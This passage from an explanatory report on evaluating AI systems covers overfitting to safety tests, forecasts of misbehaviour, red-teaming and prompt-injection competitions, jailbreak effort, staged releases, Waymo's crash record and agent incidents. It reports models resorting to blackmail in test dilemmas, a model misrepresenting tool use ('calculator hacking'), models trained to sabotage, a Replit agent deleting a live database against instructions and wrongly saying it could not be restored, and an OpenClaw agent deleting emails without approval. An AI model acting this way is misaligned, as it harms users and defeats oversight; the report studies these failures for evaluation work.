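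The researchers also tried training on conversations that looked quite different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About one twenty-eighth as much of this material produced the same improvement on the test, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. Two models could therefore both score about 1% on the test but behave differently elsewhere. An assessor who sees only the score cannot tell such models apart, and also needs to know what the developer trained on.

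The experiments used older Claude models and one family of dilemmas, and the audits were also tests, run by a model. But Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tests built from real conversations

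Williams and colleagues try to avoid several of these problems. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts the unwanted replies. Because the requests come from real use, evaluators don't have to invent scenarios, and the conversations look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

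The method also produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of requests that had caused trouble in the past. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

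Predicting the rate itself was harder. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than each alternative did:

| Alternative | Rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | All rates |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 4 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Assume the previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It did better on the cases that did change, which matter most when a developer is deciding about a new release, but even there a developer should expect some large errors. The largest concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences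 between the simulated and real software, and calculate that with a perfect copy of the software the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased agent cannot safely act on live systems. The researchers had another model simulate each tool's results, with access to the original record, a copy of the code and past tool results. A judge model then had to pick the real record from a pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

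Like any test of limited size, the simulation will usually miss very rare failures. It also depends on past requests, so it cannot cover uses that only the new model makes possible.

### Held-out tests and outside evaluators

A test not used in training can reveal problems that a test used in training misses, as the audits did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. It stays useful only if developers avoid tuning the model to its results. One safeguard is to have someone other than the developers hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind test data.

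Evaluators can test their own methods by planting faults in models. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and checked whether the usual pre-release audit would catch them. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. Five models are a small sample, and the three sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they did, so the result supports only the claim that the audit can catch open sabotage.

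Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they usually have less information. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, which provide the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations. The average error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 64% of comparisons between two models, simulations using the public data correctly predicted which model would misbehave less, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Public data is therefore useful to evaluators with no other access, but it is a weak basis for approving a release.

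### From a score to a claim

Suppose the shop's agent passes all eight runs of all 200 tasks. If the runs of each task are nearly identical, the shop has about 200 independent results, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure probability. This bound applies only to the version, harness and settings that the shop tested. To apply it to customers' requests, the shop also needs reason to believe that the tasks resemble those requests and that the agent behaves the same way with customers as it did in the test.

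In a test for a dangerous ability, one genuine success proves that the system can do the task, whereas many failures show only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts used. Someone who has a better harness and makes more attempts may still succeed.

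## Red-teaming and what it can bound

Red-teamers choose each input after seeing how the system responded to the last one, as a real attacker would. They therefore find failures that an evaluation with tasks fixed in advance misses, but their results are harder to convert into a failure probability.

### How a red-team exercise runs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether an outsider could make its agent pay a refund the policy forbids. The organisers first define the scope, which covers the version, harness and tools under attack, and the outcomes that count as failures, such as a forbidden refund but perhaps not a rude reply.

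The organisers of a red-team exercise decide what the attackers know and what resources they may use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text. The organisers should grant at least as much knowledge as a real attacker could get. They can limit resources by number of attempts, hours of work or amount of computing.

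The attackers then try inputs, study the responses and revise. Someone has to log the failed attempts too, or nobody can calculate a success rate.

Judging an agent takes more than reading its last message, because it can return a correct and harmless answer after opening data it had no permission to use (Liu, Guo and colleagues, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*). A simple program can detect some failures. For example, a researcher at the security company Lasso recommends planting a secret in the system and searching the output for that exact text (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, 2026). In Lasso's tests, models acting as attackers reported 1.5 to nearly 2 times as many successes as they achieved, so an attacker should not judge its own attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes exploit flaws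 in the scoring instead of breaking the defence.

A red-team report should give the exact input, the settings and how often the attack worked, since a success may not repeat. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models and found that many of the attacks did not work reliably.

Finally, the developer repairs the system and the attackers try again with both old and new attacks. This last step can go wrong. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI needed six hours to develop an attack that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up.

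### What different attackers sample

| Attackers | What the exercise samples | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Attacks that a few skilled people can devise in the time allowed | Ideas outside the team's experience |
| Automated attacker | Large numbers of variations that a program can generate and score | Attacks whose early versions show no measurable progress |
| Public competition | Attacks by people of mixed skill on the organisers' scenarios | Anything that the rules exclude or the prizes do not reward |
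| Bug bounty (payment for each valid report) | Failures that outsiders find and choose to report | The failed attempts, so there is no success rate |

Prizes influence what a competition finds. *Agent Red Teaming*, Gray Swan's rules for a 2025 competition, offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the highest number of successful attacks. Someone with a working attack may gain more by reusing it than by looking for a different one. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which instead rewards refining an attack.

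Bug bounties come from ordinary software, where a report usually identifies one fault that a programmer can remove. A report about a language model may describe only one of very many wordings that exploit the same weakness, which makes it harder to count distinct reports and to fix the weakness.

Nasr and colleagues compared how well people and an automated program could take over an agent in 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. But the program had one run per scenario, whereas many people attacked each one independently. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. People therefore did better than the program as a group, but an individual expert did not clearly do so. Automated attacks may compare better with human ones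 now, because in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems.

### What a search without successes proves

As in tests for dangerous abilities, one successful attack proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none only limits how often the same search would succeed if continued. Suppose an automated attacker with fixed settings makes 3,000 independent attempts on the shop's agent and all of them fail. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 further attempts by that program would succeed. This bound doesn't apply to a different program, or to a person who reads the log and tries something else.

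In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much the choice of attack matters. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that had resisted known attacks well. The strongest existing attack took over the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, so testing with only the existing attacks would have greatly understated how often an attacker could take over the agent.

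Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. A fixed set of attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but an automated search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically after about 58 queries.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, even if every attack fails. Their experiments gave the attackers ample computing power and used whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. This is the right design for finding out whether a defence can be broken, but not for measuring how much it helps against ordinary attackers. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. They left out systems that commit the agent to a plan before it reads outside material, because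 their attacks would have been bound to fail in most scenarios.

### Repeated attempts

The pass@k formula also applies to attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

With 300 attempts it is 95%.

This calculation holds only if every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. As with ordinary tasks, an average of 1% could also mean that the attack always works on one target in a hundred and never on the other 99. Repeating it on the same target would then not raise the chance of success.

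CAISI obtained a result between these extremes. Across five malicious tasks, its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt at every task had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

CAISI repeated the same attacks, but a real attacker can learn from each failure. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from them to raise the chance to 10% for each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success in the 100 attempts is then 99.7%, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed at 1%. A tester who measured only the early attempts could not know that the chance would rise.

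### Kinds of failure not yet found

Red-teamers also need to know how many kinds of failure they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. If N is the number of findings and n₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Suppose the shop's red team records 200 successful attacks and sorts them into 40 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This is because if we set aside one of the 200 attacks at random, its kind would be missing from the other 199 only if it was one of the 12 that appeared once, which has a 12 in 200 chance.

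The 6% estimate is the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind. If the 200 findings took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the kinds not yet found could include the worst failure.

The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. Dziemian and colleagues collected 8,648 successful attacks and identified 27 broad strategies. If each attack belonged to one strategy, at most 27 strategies could have appeared once, and the estimate could not exceed about 0.3%. If the team treated every different wording as a separate kind, nearly every attack would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. The useful level of sorting is probably the one at which a single repair would remove a whole kind of attack.

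The estimate assumes that future findings come from the same source as past ones. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption in two ways. They reuse what works, which fills the record with repeats and lowers the estimate. Among the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for further testing, one person had contributed a group of 63 nearly identical ones, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These repeats reflect that person's productivity and are not evidence that few other weaknesses remain. Attackers also switch methods when the developer makes repairs. If the shop successfully closes all 40 known kinds, every later finding will be of a new kind, even though the estimate was 6%.

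### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, which participants could appeal to human experts. Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition with $40,000 in prizes and a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

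| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success rate by another unit | 12.7% of user sessions | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

Each competition gives two rates that differ by a factor of about four, because an attempt is a smaller unit than a session or a submission. In the 2025 competition, participants broke every model on every type of target behaviour, which gives a far higher success rate, 100%, when the unit is a pairing of model and behaviour type. All three figures are correct, and a news report could quote any of them as "the attack success rate".

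In the successor, the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Capability was a poor guide to resistance, as the correlation between a model's score on a science test and its attack success rate was weak enough to be due to chance.

Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. They did not necessarily keep finding new weaknesses, because reusing an old attack would produce the same trend.

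Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts overall. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each scenario received about 320. For a scenario with no successes, the 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a competition of this size cannot rule out a weakness that a patient attacker could exploit, even in scenarios where every attempt failed.

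Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so the rates are too high for a typical attacker. But the rates also average over beginners and careless attempts, so a skilled attacker may succeed much more often.

The competitions also produced attacks that developers can reuse. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of theirs and ran them on 19 models. A single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and with 10 to 100 queries most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. In the successor competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken one of the weakest models worked on Opus.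 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern. A strong model will therefore probably resist attacks collected from weak ones, but this is little evidence that it is secure.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many comparisons between attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. A comparison is sound only if the two rates refer to comparable quantities and the studies measure them accurately.

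Chouldechova and colleagues examine one paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, while the established method had one. With 392 independent chances, a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once with 98% probability. The researchers also tested 160 requests from another study on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, without any attack method. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in the original study had scored 88% with a similar but not identical judge, so much of that method's apparent advantage may have come from the number of tries.

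The requests can also be a poor test. In the same study, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable, so a high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

A judge's errors can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half of the time, and a judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately on each system.

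Even success rates from a single competition can mislead. Nasr and colleagues ran the same challenge with and without a filter for suspicious text. Against one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or the attackers had learned more by the time they attacked the filtered one.

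An average also mixes trivial and serious failures. CAISI's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task's results separately.

### The effect of the harness

The software around the model, called the harness, can also change red-teaming results. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) describes a study in which Lasso changed only the harness and kept the model, instructions, tools and targets the same. The choice of harness could influence red-teaming performance as much as the choice of model. But TechTalks reports that the two harnesses looked almost identical when averaged over 1,000 runs, so the differences can only appear when the results are broken down.

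Studies of ordinary agent tasks disagree about how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 coding tasks, and each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. But token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If attacking agents show similar differences, a harness that hardly changes the success rate per attempt could still let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money.

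A red-team result for a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence about the same model in another product. The shop needs to attack its own agent, configured with the tools and permissions it will have in service.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed the research and recent exercises in the AI industry and found no settled view of what red-teaming involves or what role it should play in regulation. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but object to presenting it as an answer to every possible risk. They say this verges on *security theater*, which means measures that look protective but add little protection. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

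Practitioners accept part of this criticism. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and many open questions about method. In response, it offers eight lessons and case studies from Microsoft's red-teaming of more than 100 products. It argues that red-teaming should go beyond safety tests of the model alone and imitate real attacks on the complete system. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still be part of a product that gives an attacker access to someone's files, and only an attack on the product would reveal this.

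The number of products measures how much experience the lessons draw on, not how much safer the products became. Exercises such as CAISI's, which found serious failures that existing tests had missed, are better evidence that red-teaming is worthwhile. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that aims to find examples of failure. The charge of theater is most convincing when a developer announces that experts attacked a system but does not disclose the scope, budget, findings or repairs. Readers then cannot tell whether a search that found little was thorough.

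### Effort to break as a measure

If a determined attacker can break every system, a pass-or-fail result does not help anyone choose between them. Red-teamers can instead measure how much work a successful attack takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for *universal jailbreaks*, which are attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. UK AISI found one for every system it had tested. However, it also compared how long an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

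Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, a UK AISI researcher says that breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time varied from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Models with public weights offer even less protection, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

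Hours of effort are easier to relate to a real threat than a success rate is. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will probably stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. Measuring hours also shows improvement that a pass-or-fail test would miss, since both models UK AISI tested would have failed.

But a single breaking time gives only a very rough estimate of the average. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. One observed time of 7 hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, the breaking times of two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. UK AISI's comparison is more convincing than this calculation suggests, because the later model also resisted publicly known attacks. Several teams working independently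 would still give a much better estimate.

Red teams should also record unsuccessful searches. If a team stops after 40 hours without a success, the time to success should be recorded as "more than 40 hours". Leaving that result out makes the system look weaker than it is. Nasr and colleagues' typical query counts have this limitation because they cover only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

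The effort needed to break a safeguard also falls once an attack becomes known. The first expert may need seven hours, but anyone who obtains the finished attack may need only minutes, as with the earlier of UK AISI's two models. Automated methods can also reduce the skill required. A measured breaking time therefore shows only how long it took to find an attack at the time of the test. How long the safeguard keeps protecting users also depends on how quickly an attack spreads and how quickly the developer blocks it.

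## Operating records and incidents after release

Some failures appear only after release, because customers make requests that no tester thought of and attackers keep learning. A developer can limit the harm by releasing the system in stages and counting uses and failures from the first day.

### Releasing in stages

The shop could start by having its agent draft replies that staff check before sending. The shop could count the agent's failures from their corrections, with little harm to customers. The agent could then answer a few customers directly and pay refunds of up to £20, with larger refunds allowed later. Each limit caps the harm but also restricts what the shop can learn. When the shop lifts the refund limit, it has no record of the agent paying larger refunds correctly.

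Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 requests and the shop receives 10,000 requests a day. At any stage, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The size of the stage determines how long that takes:

| Share of requests | Uses a day | Time to reach 30,000 uses | Chance of a failure in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 days | 7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 days | 50% |
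| 50% | 5,000 | 6 days | 97% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 3 days | 99.9% |

A week at 1% without a failure is therefore almost no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It does make frequent failures unlikely, since 700 uses without a failure give an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 230.

The shop can use the same formula to decide when to expand. After n clean uses, the bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so at n/3 uses a day the shop should expect at most about one failure a day. By this rule, it can move to 1,000 uses a day after 3,000 clean uses, and to 10,000 a day after 30,000. A shop that starts at 100 uses a day would reach full release after two months. If one failure a day is too many, the shop needs longer stages or tighter limits on what the agent may do.

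The shop should also decide in advance what to do after a failure. Suppose it repairs the agent, restarts the count and expands after 30,000 clean uses in a row. If the repairs don't help, the agent still has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass, after about 19 failures on average. Limiting the number of restarts prevents this.

To compare the agent with the staff who did the work before, the shop can randomly assign each request to one or the other. Busy seasons and unusual customers then affect both groups alike. But comparing two rare failure rates takes far more data. If staff fail once in 10,000 requests and the agent twice, the shop needs about 235,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 47 days with an even split.

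### How delay adds to the harm

Failures continue until somebody notices one and switches the agent off. Let λ be the number of failures a day, d the share of failures that anyone reports, and T the number of days from a reported failure to the shutdown. Then

expected failures before shutdown = 1/d + λT

The first term counts failures up to and including the first one that somebody will report. The second counts those that happen while the report is on its way and the engineers respond. If customers report half of the failures and the agent fails once in 10,000 uses, the expected totals are:

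| Uses a day | Shutdown after 14 days | Shutdown after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,402 | 102 |

Responding quickly hardly matters in a small trial, where the shop would gain more by noticing a larger share of the failures. At a million uses a day, nearly all of the harm comes from the delay in responding.

Each stage of the release also has to last longer than the delay between an error and its discovery. If customers discover wrong refunds only on their monthly bank statements, two weeks without complaints doesn't justify expanding the release.

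### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, probably has the best-documented public record of any AI system that acts without supervision. It expanded in stages, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. It added freeways around three cities only in 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had since allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

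By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
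| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's analysts included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because the mileage total includes the miles of every vehicle in a collision. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would understate the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

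The analysts also corrected the injury-crash comparison for underreporting, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction without any such correction, so the result probably does not depend on the estimate.

The analysts could not adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, tested the effect of the car's age. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

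Waymo did the main analysis itself and has an interest in the result. However, it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

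The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo with human drivers using about 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the study covered 2021 to 2024 and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both results may be right, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

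### Common injuries, rare deaths and changing software

The evidence on ordinary injuries is strong. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020, and no plausible error in the human baseline would explain a difference that large.

Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, so good results from old versions could hide worse results from new ones. Comparing successive editions of the analysis gives a partial check. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure after 220 million miles, to the end of March 2026. For the figure to stay at 82%, the reduction in the latest three months alone must have been roughly 80% to 85%, so the recent versions are about as good as the old ones on average.

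A single update is much harder to judge. The fleet drives about four million miles and has about three injury crashes a week. An update that doubled the crash rate would produce about five in its first week, which could easily happen by chance. The record is therefore better evidence about Waymo's general practice of testing and updating than about the version on the road today.

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable result. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles assumed no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The category "serious injury or death" is more informative. Waymo had about three such crashes, while the human rate would have produced about 58. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's long-run average over that distance is unlikely to exceed nine such crashes. This makes a large reduction in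 deaths plausible, but a system could prevent most serious injuries and still cause an unusual kind of fatal crash.

Conditions that cars seldom meet have little effect on a fleet's average safety record, and even millions of miles on dry roads are no evidence of how a car handles a flooded one. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026).

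### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars had driven relatively few miles on them. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates the first events and Waymo's responses:

- **April 11 and 19:** Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second. Waymo's safety committee began its review on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures.
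- **May 18:** Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- **June 8 to 29:** Waymo decided on a recall, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

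But eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

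On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" in zones where construction workers were present. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. The second concerned junctions where police direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something obstructed the officer. Waymo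 had completed the update for this second recall on November 6.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they would not have changed its injury figures even if the comparison had included freeways. But eleven entries without a collision are only weak evidence that such incidents are harmless, because the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 24%. That bound assumes the entries are independent, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, as the seven did on May 18. California's ban is therefore consistent with Waymo's good record on city streets.

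The June update did not remove the hazard. The June recall report lists 13 entries in April and May, and there were 11 in October and November. The counts are not enough to tell whether the update reduced the rate, because Waymo's comparison gives no freeway mileage for either period.

An earlier repair may also have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed to fix this, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A fleet may take months to encounter such conditions often enough to test a repair.

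### Two failures of software agents

An incident report can show in detail how a system failed, but a single report cannot show how often such failures happen.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit and posting about it. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent had access to live data as well as code, and the only safeguard against deletion was a written instruction. Lemkin had already complained that the agent overwrote code and invented data.

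The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by returning to an earlier version. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but the log of the commands it ran is better evidence than a model's explanation of its own behaviour, which is generated text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

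In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It began deleting emails without asking. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, so Yue had to run to the computer to end the process. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's earlier instructions to save space and dropped the instruction to wait.

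Yue had used the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. That record was misleading because the test inbox was too small to trigger the condensing step. After the failure, the agent wrote the approval rule into its long-term memory file. This is a weaker fix than Replit's separation of databases, because the agent can still fail to follow a written rule. An email account that does not let the agent delete messages would prevent the failure even if the agent ignored every instruction.

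### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Several organisations collect such cases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. It relies largely on news reports and groups articles about the same event into a single entry.

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one incident. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in another database, The Machine Record, treats both November recalls and the California ban as one case. Counting each car in a closed lane would give eleven for the autumn alone. Databases that rely on press reports can also repeat their mistakes. The entry cites a report that the recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that is the figure from the June recall, and later reports give 4,488.

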